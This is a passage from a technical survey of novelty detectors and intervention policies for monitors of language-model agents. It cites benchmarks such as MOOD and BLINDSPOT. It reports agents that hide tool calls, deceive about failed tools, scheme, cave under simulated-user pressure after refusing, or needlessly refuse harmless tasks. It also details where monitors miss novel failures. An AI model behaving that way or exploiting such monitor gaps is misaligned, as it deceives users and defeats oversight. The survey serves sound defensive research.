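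Most of Li and colleagues' experiments use images, so their error rates are weak evidence about agents. Their explanation probably applies to agents too, because a monitor's classifier also learns only the distinctions it needs to predict its training labels.

### State, action and history

A detector can miss an unfamiliar action if it checks only the state, or an unfamiliar use of a familiar action if it checks only the action. For example, the logs may contain many customer files and many shared links, but no shared link to a customer file. The Mahalanobis distance can account for this combination if its vector describes both the state and the proposed action.

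Another option is to predict the next state from the current state and action, and treat a large error as a sign of novelty. Mittag and colleagues include a version that draws several predictions from each model in an ensemble and keeps the smallest error. Prediction error can reveal that an action no longer has its usual effect, even when the resulting state looks ordinary. But it can be computed only after the action, which is too late to stop an email from being sent.

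Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander with nine kinds of disturbance. Several accurately detected corrupted observations, but delayed observations and changes in the effects of actions remained difficult to detect. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly found that leading detectors failed on disturbances correlated over time. A delayed observation may look normal by itself, so a detector needs the preceding steps to identify the problem.

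If the history is included, a sensitive detector will flag every step after the monitor's first refusal as unfamiliar, whether the agent has gone back to editing its summary or is looking for another way to send the file. A detector that leaves out the refusal can distinguish these cases more easily, but it relies on the same assumption as a state summary that omits it. Running both versions would at least show which alarms are due to the refusal alone.

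### Setting the threshold

*Split conformal calibration* turns any novelty score into an alarm with a known false-alarm rate on familiar data. The builder sets aside n familiar examples that played no part in fitting the detector, computes their scores and sorts them. For a false-alarm rate of α, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) sets the threshold at the kth smallest score, where

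k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

and the brackets mean rounding up. The detector raises an alarm when a new score exceeds the threshold. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses the same rule for a robot.

With 199 examples and α at 5%, k is 190. If a new familiar example comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 190th calibration score only if it takes one of the top ten places, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution.

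A rate of 1% requires at least 99 examples, and with exactly 99 the threshold is the highest score among them. Wang, Wei and colleagues collected 30 runs for each household task. With 30 examples, the lowest rate possible under the rule is 1/31, or about 3%.

#### What the guarantee covers

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the builder might have drawn. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) stress that a builder with an unlucky set can have a higher rate for as long as they use it. With 199 examples, the true rate will be between about 3% and 8% for nine out of ten calibration sets. Bates and colleagues also provide a stricter method that keeps the rate within its limit for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%, though it can catch fewer outliers.

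They also show that alarms that share a calibration set are not independent, which matters if a monitor pools weak evidence from many runs. A standard method for combining the evidence should wrongly report an outlier 5% of the time, but in their large-sample calculation it did so 20.5% of the time when there were three times as many new examples as calibration examples.

The steps of a single run are not independent either. A simple remedy is to treat each run as one example and use its highest score, as Lin and colleagues did for DreamGuard's risk scores. The guarantee then applies to the share of harmless runs with any alarm, but only if new runs resemble the calibration runs, which they may not after an intervention. Conformal methods can correct for a known shift by weighting each calibration score by its coverage ratio, but no weighting can represent states that are absent from the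 calibration set.

#### Why it says nothing about hazards

The quantile rule uses only familiar examples, so it cannot guarantee that the detector will catch anything unfamiliar. A detector that scored every input at random would pass calibration. With α at 1%, it would flag 1% of familiar inputs and 1% of new hazards. A detector that gave new hazards unusually low scores would catch even fewer of them, with the same guarantee on false alarms for familiar inputs.

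*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains that unnoticed outliers in the calibration data make a detector less sensitive. Suppose ten of the 199 calibration examples are really outliers and have the ten highest scores. The threshold then lies above all 189 ordinary scores. The false-alarm rate falls from 5% to at most about 0.5%, but the detector will also miss many hazards that it would have caught with clean data.

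### Unforeseen failures in conversations

Measuring how many new hazards a detector catches requires testing it on hazards that were not in its training data. This is hard with existing safety classifiers because their training data are vast and often secret. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own classifiers on a restricted dataset for a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

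The set had about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, plus about 534,000 ordinary examples of following instructions. It excluded seven types of failure that the researchers kept for testing: jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), deception about missing tools or failed tool calls, hidden tool calls, insecure code, scheming, extreme sycophancy, and attempts to control the user.

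The researchers trained a *guard model*, a language model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, and added a weighted novelty score to its output. They chose the largest weight that did not reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations the guard flagged (its recall). They set every threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows the percentage of conversations flagged when the guard was built on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

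| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Deception about tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
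| Controlling the user | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average of these eight sets | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| Average of the seven held-out types | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |
| Harmless conversations in Swahili | 0.0 | 10.9 | 98.4 | 97.8 |

Feng and colleagues report that average recall rose from 39% to 45%, but that average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, which the guard already caught 91% of the time. On the seven failure types held out of training, recall rose from 31% to 39%, so the guard still missed about three in five of those failures.

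The average also combines very different results. Novelty scores helped most with jailbreaks and scheming, but hardly helped with deception about tools, hidden tool calls or insecure code, which are the failures most like those of a tool-using agent. A random score would flag 1% of each, and the guard with both detectors flagged less than that on two of the three. The dilution described earlier weakened the perplexity score. The Mahalanobis distance did better, but its best result on these three types was 8.5%.

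Feng and colleagues also compared adding detectors with using a larger guard. A guard built on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had an average recall of 29.3% alone and 36.7% with both detectors. A 32-billion-parameter guard, about 20 times larger, reached 36.0% alone. The small guard with both detectors matched the large one, but its 0.7-point lead is too small to show that it was better. Detectors helped less consistently in the Gemma family. Adding both to the 27-billion-parameter guard raised recall by only 0.4 points, while adding the Mahalanobis distance alone raised it by 2.6.

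#### Harmless but unfamiliar

The last row of the table shows that adding the Mahalanobis distance can cause many false alarms. Feng and colleagues translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them, but with the Mahalanobis distance it flagged 98.4%. The 1% false-alarm rate did not hold here because it applied only to conversations like those in the calibration set.

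The detector was right in the sense that Swahili was unfamiliar. In *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) conclude that a novelty alert is not enough to determine an input's consequences. They propose also showing a human operator how the system arrived at its output, so that the operator can tell a failure from a successful adaptation.

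Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut the false alarms to 7.6%, and average recall on the other test sets stayed at 44.8%. So a builder can reduce false alarms from a known source with only a few examples. But MOOD has no harmful conversations in Swahili, so the experiment doesn't show whether the added examples would make harmful Swahili conversations look familiar to the detector too. Adding a few harmless runs with refusals would raise the same doubt.

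### Errors and novelty in agent runs

MOOD scores conversations, whereas a monitor has to score an agent's run as it unfolds. Several recent detectors do this, but most detect errors rather than unfamiliar states. An agent that makes up a sales figure may produce a run that looks ordinary, while an agent that correctly uses a new calendar tool is in an unfamiliar state without having made an error.

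In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to detect errors, using more than 60,000 runs, half of them with errors. To create the errors, they took successful runs, inserted a mistake at a chosen step and had a language model continue from there. The mistakes included faulty reasoning, pointless loops and carrying on after a task was finished or impossible. The fine-tuned model detected errors with 82.5% recall (the share of errors it caught) and 82.9% precision (the share of its alarms that were correct). It identified both the faulty step and what was wrong with it 53.8% of the time. Before fine-tuning, the same model had a recall of 69.0% and found the step 5.5% of the time.

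An error detector trained without household tasks found errors in them almost as well as one trained with them, scoring 83.1 compared with 83.8 on a measure that combines precision and recall. This is encouraging evidence that such a detector can work in an unfamiliar setting. However, the same procedure had inserted the errors in every setting, so the detector had already seen these kinds of mistake in training.

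Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, comes closer to novelty detection, because the monitors learn only from healthy runs. One of them predicts a numerical description of each step from the steps before it and adds up the surprises as the run goes on. Its running total is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ),

where zₜ is the standardised surprise at step t and κ is an allowance for normal variation. A series of slightly odd steps can therefore set off an alarm even if no single step would. Dubey sets the threshold from the highest total in each healthy run.

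Dubey compared this method, which has memory, with a Mahalanobis distance that has none, on 1,002 runs with inserted failures. When a run continued for at least nine steps after the failure began, the version with memory detected 40 percentage points more of the failures. When it continued for three steps or fewer, the difference was nine points. Memory therefore helps most with slow failures and does little to stop a harmful action that immediately follows a refusal.

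The monitors detected changes in the agent's behavior much better than they detected failures. Dubey calibrated one monitor on an agent built on Qwen2.5 and applied it to an agent built on Llama 3.1 with matching tasks and tools. It raised alarms in 75% of healthy runs, and its AUROC was 0.527, close to chance. Recalibrating it on healthy runs of the new agent raised the AUROC to 0.885. Dubey did not test whether a monitor's own interventions upset its calibration in a similar way.

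Failures that arose naturally were harder to detect than inserted ones. Of 30 runs with a setting that made the agent's output more random, 11 failed, and the monitors did no better than chance at ranking failed runs above healthy ones. They caught one of three runs in which the agent made up a count. These samples are small. Two simple checks did better on larger samples. One recomputed the agent's stated total from the tool results, and the other confirmed that the agent had made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures on the first set of tasks, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, and 93% on a later set, with no false alarms in 64. On the first set, the behavioural monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms in 17% of healthy runs. Where a builder can write down what a correct run must contain, checking for it directly is more reliable than looking for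 unusual behaviour.

#### Error detectors in unfamiliar states

Like a risk model, an error detector may be unreliable in unfamiliar states. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested this on detectors meant to flag agents that follow an attacker's planted instructions. One detector was a recurrent network that read the sequence of tools an agent had called. When the researchers hid the tool names, so that every tool looked new, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674 and its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%.

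The cause was that the placeholder for unknown tools never occurred in training, so the network had learned nothing about it. Replacing a fifth of the tool names with the placeholder during training kept the false-alarm rate between 5% and 7%, even when every name was hidden. The AUROC fell only to 0.794. A monitor can also check, without a learned score, whether the logs contain the tool that the agent is about to use.

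Detectors trained on one benchmark did no better than chance on another, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. A language model with no training on either benchmark reached 0.930 when asked whether each action served the user's request. General knowledge may therefore help in states that the logs don't cover. However, the prompt's developers had already evaluated it on the second benchmark, which may explain some of this result.

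### How many alarms are real

A false-alarm rate that sounds low for one step can be high for a whole run. If each step of a harmless run has a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in 50 steps is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

Alarms tend to cluster, because a run that looks odd at one step often looks odd at the next. The share of harmless runs with an alarm could therefore be anywhere from 1%, if the same runs trigger alarms at every step, to 50%, if no run has more than one. If alarms were independent, keeping the share at 1% would require a rate of about 0.02% per step, or one in 5,000. Calibrating on each run's highest score keeps the share at 1% without assuming independence.

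*E-valuator* (2025) offers another way to control false alarms over a whole run. At each step, it tests whether the scores so far from an existing error detector look more like those of unsuccessful runs than successful ones. It needs examples of both kinds of run, so it suits known kinds of failure better than new ones.

Rarity is a separate problem. Let π be the share of steps that are hazardous, R the recall and F the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

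π · R / (π · R + (1 − π) · F).

Suppose one step in 1,000 brings a new hazard, and the detector catches half of these hazards but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the other steps. In 100,000 steps, it would catch 50 of the 100 hazards and raise 999 false alarms on the other 99,900 steps, so fewer than 5% of its alarms would be real. Catching every hazard would raise this only to about 9%. If the detector still caught only half the hazards, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.05% for half the alarms to be real.

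Test sets with many failures conceal how often a detector's alarms would be false when failures are rare. If TrajAD's precision and recall both refer to runs with errors, its false-alarm rate is about 17%. If only 2% of runs contained an error, about 9% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 83% on its balanced test set. Abbasi and colleagues made the same calculation for one of their detectors, which had a respectable AUROC of 0.879. With attacks in 2% of runs, it would raise 12 false alarms for every real one. The share of alarms that were real was 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks.

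After an intervention, both the hazard rate and the false-alarm rate may differ from those in the logs. Hazards may be more common because the agent has just tried something the monitor flagged as dangerous, which would make an alarm more informative. But harmless steps may be unfamiliar too. If a detector flags nearly all of them, as it did with Swahili, an alarm indicates little more than that an intervention has occurred. A monitor that responds by intervening again could then keep interrupting a harmless run until it fails.

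## Deciding what to do in an unfamiliar state

When a novelty detector raises an alarm, the risk estimate for that step is based on little data, but the action may still be harmless. The monitor's builder has to choose a response before anyone knows what the unfamiliar states will be. The monitor could treat the state as dangerous and block the action, treat the risk as unknown and refer the action to a person, or let the agent continue within limits and record what happens. There is a good case for each, and the best choice depends mostly on how bad a harm, a check and a delay would each be.

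### Treating the unfamiliar as dangerous

A low risk estimate based on a handful of harmless runs is hardly better than no estimate. Some harms are permanent, such as an outsider reading customer data, whereas an agent that holds back unnecessarily can usually do the work later. Refusing whatever is new also gives some protection against failures nobody thought to write a rule against.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, turn this idea into a theorem. Their agent is an idealised learner with many models of the world, each with a probability that it updates as it makes observations. It keeps the most probable models until together they hold more than a share β of the total probability. It then chooses the policy π with the highest value of

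min V(π, ν) over the models ν that it has kept,

where V(π, ν) is the reward it expects from π if ν is true. The closer β is to 1, the more unlikely models the agent considers, and the more pessimistic it becomes. The agent can also let a mentor, such as a person or a policy known to be safe, choose the action. It always does so when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

Let E be an event that has never happened, such as a leak of customer data. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

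1 − (1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the probability that the agent first gave to the true model. The constant c compares that with the probability it gave to a second model, which matches the real world until E happens and predicts zero reward forever after. No observation can count against the second model before E happens. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will therefore almost certainly keep it, and every plan that causes E at once then has a worst-case value of zero. Nobody has to describe E to the agent or even know that it is possible.

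The theorem assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, that some of those models can detect E, and that real rewards never fall to zero. Under similar assumptions, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. But these performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long they take, and computing the agent's choices is intractable in general.

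The required pessimism can also be extreme. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires β to be within 10⁻¹¹ of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a long initial period under the mentor could make w much larger. They also cite an experiment by Gaskett (2003) in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. The agent also avoids unprecedented events as carefully when they are good as when they are disastrous, unless the mentor brings them about.

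A real monitor can apply this idea by acting on an upper estimate of risk instead of an average. The cautious shields described earlier did this, and they too kept agents away from options that might have been safer.

### Asking someone

Asking a person can provide information that the logs don't contain, such as whether a recipient is entitled to see a file. The answer can also help with similar cases later, whereas refusing the action leaves the gap in the data.

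*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can either act or ask a mentor at each step. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance is the product of these chances over all steps. Small risks therefore accumulate. A risk of 0.1% per step leaves a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps. The agent never observes these risks and learns only from the mentor's choices. Its *regret* is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

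The first result is that if the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor falls to zero, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case, meaning it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions. Knowing the right action in one region gives no information about the others, so an agent that rarely asks has to guess in most of them.

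To get a positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's actions carry over between similar situations. Let μ(x, a) be the chance that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action there. They require

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for some constant L, much like the assumption behind the earlier bounds for unlogged states. They also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes. Their algorithm then makes both the regret and the share of steps with questions approach zero as the number of steps grows.

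Before acting on its own choice, the algorithm finds the most similar situation in which the mentor chose the same action and checks whether even that situation is too different from the current one. For example, an office agent could share a customer file only if the mentor had shared something similar, even if the mentor had often worked with customer files.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to environments where actions have lasting consequences and nobody resets the agent. Over T steps, their bounds on the number of questions and the lost reward both grow roughly as

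T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)),

where n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. Ignoring constants, a million steps could require about 32,000 questions with one dimension and 530,000 with ten. These are worst-case bounds, but they show why the researchers say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also needs exact distances between states, which is like having a perfect novelty detector. Starting with logged data could reduce the questions considerably. Even then, the guarantee is only that the agent does nearly as well as its mentor, and the mentor in the model always answers at once.

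An agent's internal state may be a poor guide to when it should ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) tested several triggers for requesting help on an agent playing CoinRun, a video game in which agents tend to learn a goal other than reaching the coin. Asking for help consistently improved performance. But triggers based on the agent's internal state led it to ask only after it had made mistakes, apparently because that state did not represent the coin at all.

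Language-model agents can also stop and ask when their instructions tell them to. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with ambiguous instructions and serious possible consequences. In one task, an agent had to send all of a user's Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contained two addresses. An agent that had only been given permission to quit noticed the problem and sent the money anyway. When it was also told explicitly when to quit, the agent stopped and asked which address to use.

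Across the models, the explicit instructions raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Permission alone raised safety by 0.17. Claude 4 Sonnet improved its safety score from 1.01 to 2.22 but quit 72% of the tasks. GPT-5 quit only 12% and improved from 1.78 to 2.11. Llama 3.1 8B never quit and did not improve.

Quitting would probably reduce helpfulness more in ordinary work than it did in these tests. The researchers chose tasks in which going ahead was often a mistake, and most models already scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness. An agent that makes no risky tool calls also gets full marks for safety, so frequent quitting raises the safety score almost automatically. The tasks were ambiguous but not necessarily unfamiliar.

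The quitting instructions included a useful exception for cases where the agent can first learn more through safe actions. For example, an office agent could check who has access to a shared folder before putting a file there. The check takes seconds, and the agent may then not need to ask a person.

### Letting the agent continue within limits

Most unfamiliar states are harmless, and an agent that stops at every one is of little use. Flehmig and colleagues distinguish changes in what an input looks like from changes in what the right response is. An invoice in a new layout is the first kind of change, and a new rule about who may receive invoices is the second. A capable agent should handle the new layout, so a monitor that stops it there raises a false alarm. Stopping also prevents anyone from finding out whether the action would have been safe.

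*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri et al., 2026) measures both unsafe actions and needless refusals. Its benchmark has 35 scenarios and 22 attack families, and runs average 14.7 turns. A simulated user adapts to the agent's replies, for instance by claiming that a manager has already approved a request. Some scenarios have a matching harmless version. In one pair, the user asks the agent to send a confidential report either to an outsider without approval or to a colleague allowed to see it.

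Claude Opus 4.6 took the unsafe action in 4% of attacks but completed only 74% of the matching harmless tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on both, with 2% and 95%. An agent can therefore be safer without refusing more often if it is better at distinguishing attacks from harmless tasks. Small differences in these results deserve little weight because the reported figures are not fully consistent. Llama-3.3-70B reportedly completed 98% of the harmless tasks and needlessly refused 9%, which totals 107% even though each run has only one outcome.

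Limits make this approach much more defensible, because they can reduce the harm even when nobody knows the risk. A monitor might allow an unfamiliar payment up to a small amount, or let the agent write a message but not send it. Limits work less well when one small action can do serious damage, such as leaking a password that gives access to the whole system. Many small harms can also add up to a large one, so the limit should apply to the whole run as well as to each action.

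### When a check is worth its cost

These answers mostly disagree about costs and probabilities, which a builder can write down. Let p be the probability that an action causes harm, H the cost of the harm and c the cost of a check. If the check always prevents the harm, going ahead without it costs p · H on average, so checking is cheaper when

p > c / H.

If a harm would be 200 times as bad as the burden of checking for it, a check is worth making when the risk is above 0.5%. In the earlier example of a detector for rare hazards, just under 5% of the alarms were real. That is almost ten times the threshold, so a quick and reliable check would be worth making after every alarm.

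Reversibility changes H. Suppose someone can undo the harm 95% of the time at a cost of 2. The expected cost of the harm falls from 200 to

0.05 · 200 + 0.95 · 2 = 11.9,

and the break-even risk rises to about 8.4%. This assumes that someone notices the harm in time. In BLINDSPOT, the specification of each tool has a field for whether its effects are reversible, and a monitor could read such a field before applying the rule.

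For p, the builder could use a smoothed average or an upper estimate. With the smoothing described earlier, the estimated risk of a state with no recorded harm falls below 0.5% after 199 visits. The 95% upper bound doesn't fall that low until 598 visits. For the reversible action, the average needs 10 visits and the upper bound needs 35. The average gives the lowest expected loss if the assumptions behind the smoothing are right. The upper bound leads to more checks, but it guards against the tendency of underestimated risks to pass the threshold. It is probably the better choice when harm is permanent, while the average is often good enough when harm is easy to reverse.

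#### An imperfect or slow reviewer

Suppose the reviewer catches only a share q of harmful actions and wrongly refuses a share f of harmless ones. Let D be the cost of waiting for the reply and V the value of a harmless action. Checking then costs

c + D + p · (1 − q) · H + (1 − p) · f · V

on average, and blocking the action outright costs (1 − p) · V. The table shows the cheapest choice at each level of risk, with c = 1, H = 200 and V = 10.

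| Reviewer | Let it proceed | Check | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect and immediate | Below 0.5% | 0.5% to 90% | Above 90% |
| Catches 60% of harmful actions | Below 0.8% | 0.8% to 10% | Above 10% |
| Catches 60%, and waiting costs 4 | Below 4.2% | 4.2% to 5.6% | Above 5.6% |
| Same, and wrongly refuses 10% of harmless actions | Below 4.8% | Never | Above 4.8% |

In these invented figures, checking is best over almost the whole range of risks if the reviewer is perfect, but it is never best if the reviewer is slow and makes mistakes in both directions. Too many false alarms can make a good reviewer slow and error-prone, because the queue gets longer and each case gets less attention.

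The builder also has to decide what happens if the reviewer doesn't reply. A request for approval then only delays the action if it goes ahead after a time limit, and blocks it otherwise. The builder can choose between these defaults using the same calculation, leaving the reviewer out of it.

### Where each response leaves the agent

Asif and colleagues list nine responses a system could make at a risky step. Two of them, allowing the action and consulting the policy first, do little by themselves to change the agent's path. The table compares the other seven by where the agent is likely to end up.

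| Response | What happens | Does it leave the agent somewhere better understood? |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | The agent continues with a warning in its context | Rarely, because the situation is the same and the history is more unusual |
| Narrow the scope | The agent does only the permitted part of the action | Yes, if the logs contain the narrower action |
| Undo | The system restores an earlier state | Partly, because the surroundings are familiar but the agent may remember the attempt |
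| Ask for clarification | The user explains what they want | Often, because the task becomes clearer and ordinary logs may contain similar exchanges |
| Request approval | An authorised person accepts or rejects the action | Not if they accept, because the agent then enters the same unfamiliar state |
| Block | The action does not happen | Only if the agent's next choice is a common one |
| Escalate | A person or a higher-level process takes the decision | Yes while a person is in charge, but the agent may later resume from a state it has never produced |

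A manager who approves an unusual file transfer accepts the risk, but the risk model still has no data on what follows. The monitor should therefore stay cautious after an approved action.

An approval can also go out of date. One of BLINDSPOT's attacks reuses an approval that was valid earlier in the run but no longer is. A monitor can protect against this by tying each approval to a particular action, recipient and time, and by checking it with the system that issued it instead of relying on the conversation.

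Asif and colleagues propose choosing the *minimal safe intervention*, the least burdensome response that prevents the harm. They return to a saved copy of the run just before the risky step and compare what would happen under each response. This isolates the effect of the response, because everything before it is identical. They separate outcomes they obtained by rerunning the environment from those they only estimated. However, they report no results comparing the responses, so BLINDSPOT does not yet show whether a warning or a block works better.

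Their results show that an initial refusal may not last. GPT-4o completed the unsafe action in 27% of the attacks it had first refused, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 47% and Mistral Large 3 in 60%. The strongest models did so in 5% to 10%, but some of these figures are doubtful. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 4% of attacks reportedly went from refusal to an unsafe action, but only 2% ended in an unsafe action at all. These refusals came from the agents, under pressure from a simulated user. A separate monitor would not give in to persuasion in the same way, but it could still miss the same request in a new form. It should record what it refused and scrutinize later actions with the same purpose more closely.

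### When stopping does harm

So far, blocking has cost only the value of the lost action. Some tasks are dangerous to leave unfinished. If stopping costs an extra S, letting the agent continue is cheaper than blocking as long as

p · H < (1 − p) · V + S.

With H = 200, V = 10 and S = 50, the break-even risk rises from 4.8% to about 29%. An agent halfway through moving a database might be in this position. The best time to ask is before the move begins, when S is still zero.

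The software can also reduce S. BLINDSPOT's tools make all the changes from one call together or not at all, so blocking a call never leaves it half done. A task that needs several calls can still stop between them. A builder can mark the points where stopping is safe and let the agent reach the next one unless the danger is immediate.

In other cases, the agent's job is to prevent harm. Flehmig and colleagues describe an agent for hydrogen refuelling that looks for signs of a leak, alerts an operator and starts the ventilation. A leak would produce unusual sensor readings, so a monitor that halted the agent in unfamiliar states could halt it when ventilation was needed. Doing nothing is not safe in this case, so the fallback should be to start the ventilation and call the operator.

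### Matching the response to the situation

The table assumes that the state is unfamiliar and that the builder has already estimated the costs.

| Situation | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any harm would be small or easy to reverse | Let the agent continue within limits and record the outcome | A check would probably cost more than it saved |
| A safe lookup could settle the doubt | Have the agent look first | It costs little and may make a question unnecessary |
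| The instructions are ambiguous | Ask the user | The missing information is about what the user wants |
| A narrower action would achieve most of the task | Narrow the scope | It limits the harm and may return the agent to a familiar state |
| Harm would be permanent, and a reliable reviewer can reply quickly | Request approval for that exact action | Checking pays even at a low risk |
| Harm would be permanent, nobody suitable can reply in time, and stopping is safe | Block if the upper estimate of risk is above break-even | The agent can do the work later, but nobody can undo the harm |
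| A harmful but reversible action has already happened | Undo it and tell a person before the agent tries again | The agent may otherwise repeat the action |
| The agent is partway through a task that is dangerous to leave unfinished | Let it reach the next safe stopping point, and alert a person | Stopping now could do more harm than continuing |
| The agent's job is to control an emergency | Start the prepared emergency procedure and escalate | Doing nothing could let the emergency get worse |
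| The monitor has already intervened several times in the same run | Escalate | Another interruption would make the history still less familiar |

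## Designing interventions that keep the agent in familiar states

By the time a novelty detector raises an alarm, every possible response, including the monitor's own fallback, may take the agent further into states that the logs barely cover. A monitor can avoid this situation by intervening earlier, if it can predict which familiar actions lead to it. Most methods for predicting this come from robotics, and two recent projects have applied similar calculations to language-model agents.

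### When a one-step check is too late

Suppose the office agent has to write a report on customer data that keep changing. It can export a copy of the database, or lock the database so that nobody changes it while the agent works. Both actions are common in the logs. But the logging software usually lost its connection once the database was locked, so the logs contain very little about what agents did after locking it.

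| First action | Times logged | Best-recorded next action | Times logged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export a copy | 900 | Write the report from the copy | 850 |
| Lock the database | 700 | Unlock it | 4 |

A novelty detector that requires 100 recorded visits allows either action. If the agent locks the database, the detector raises an alarm on the next step, whatever the agent proposes. The alarm is correct, but by then no familiar action is available to the monitor.

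The remedy is to score an action by the rarest step that the agent will have to take from then on, assuming that it follows the best-recorded route. If N(s, a) is the number of times the logs contain action a in state s, the score is

F(s, a) = min{ N(s, a), max F(s′, a′) over the next actions a′ },

where s′ is the state that a leads to. If the run ends after a, the score is simply N(s, a). Exporting a copy scores 850 and locking the database scores 4, so with a minimum of 100, the monitor permits only the export. To take safety into account as well, the builder can set N to zero for any action that the risk model rates as too dangerous. A high score then means that the agent has at least one way to continue that is both safe and familiar at every step.

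Checking a fixed number of steps ahead is not enough. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) shows that for any planning horizon there is a data set on which a planner fails, even if it predicts the results of its actions perfectly. Every step within its horizon is familiar, but the first step commits it to reaching a state where every action is rare in the data. The recursion avoids this because each score accounts for all the steps that follow.

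### Density models and barrier functions

A robot's states are continuous and almost never repeat exactly, so Kang and colleagues replace counts with an estimated probability density P. Their *Lyapunov density model* is

G(s, a) = max{ −log P(s, a), min G(s′, a′) over the next actions a′ }.

This is the same recursion with the signs reversed, because −log P is high for rare steps. The name comes from Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system stays near a resting point. If G(s, a) is at most −log c, the agent can continue forever without taking a step whose density is below c.

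The guarantee holds only if G is correct and actions have predictable results. Kang and colleagues prove a weaker version for cases where the errors in learning G are bounded, but it generally becomes looser the further ahead one looks. They acknowledge that a learned model may be wrong even in familiar states.

In simulations of a one-legged hopper, a lunar lander and a patient whose blood glucose needed managing, planning with the Lyapunov density model earned more reward than checking density or ensemble disagreement one step at a time. This comparison used the best threshold for each method. The hopper's behavior depended heavily on the threshold. It fell over with a loose one, hopped to its target with an intermediate one, and stood still with a strict one, which kept it in familiar states but also kept it from reaching the target.

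Logs are especially valuable when they show agents getting into difficulty and recovering. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a system that spirals outwards unless something pushes it back. An agent could use most of the high-density region when the data came from a controller that kept steering the system back, but could stay in high-density states only very near the centre when the data came from small random pushes.

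Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, extended the idea to camera images and needed only safe demonstrations. A neural network compresses each image into a short vector x, and another learns a function B(x) that is positive in familiar states and negative elsewhere. For examples of unfamiliar states, the method takes actions that the demonstrators would rarely have chosen and simulates one step. The filter then picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

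rate of change of B ≥ −γ(B),

where γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. B may fall quickly while it is large, but it has to stop falling when it reaches zero.

In one test, the controller always drove a simulated car straight ahead, although the corridor had corners. The barrier function cut the time the car spent in collision with a wall from 81% to 1.6%. A filter that allowed only actions common in the demonstrations cut it to 8.8% at its strictest setting, and one based on ensemble disagreement barely helped. The comparison somewhat favours the barrier function, because the other two filters let the original action through whenever they found no acceptable one among 200 random candidates.

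Training enforces the condition on B only at sampled points, so Castañeda and colleagues can't guarantee that the car stays in familiar states.

### UNISafe

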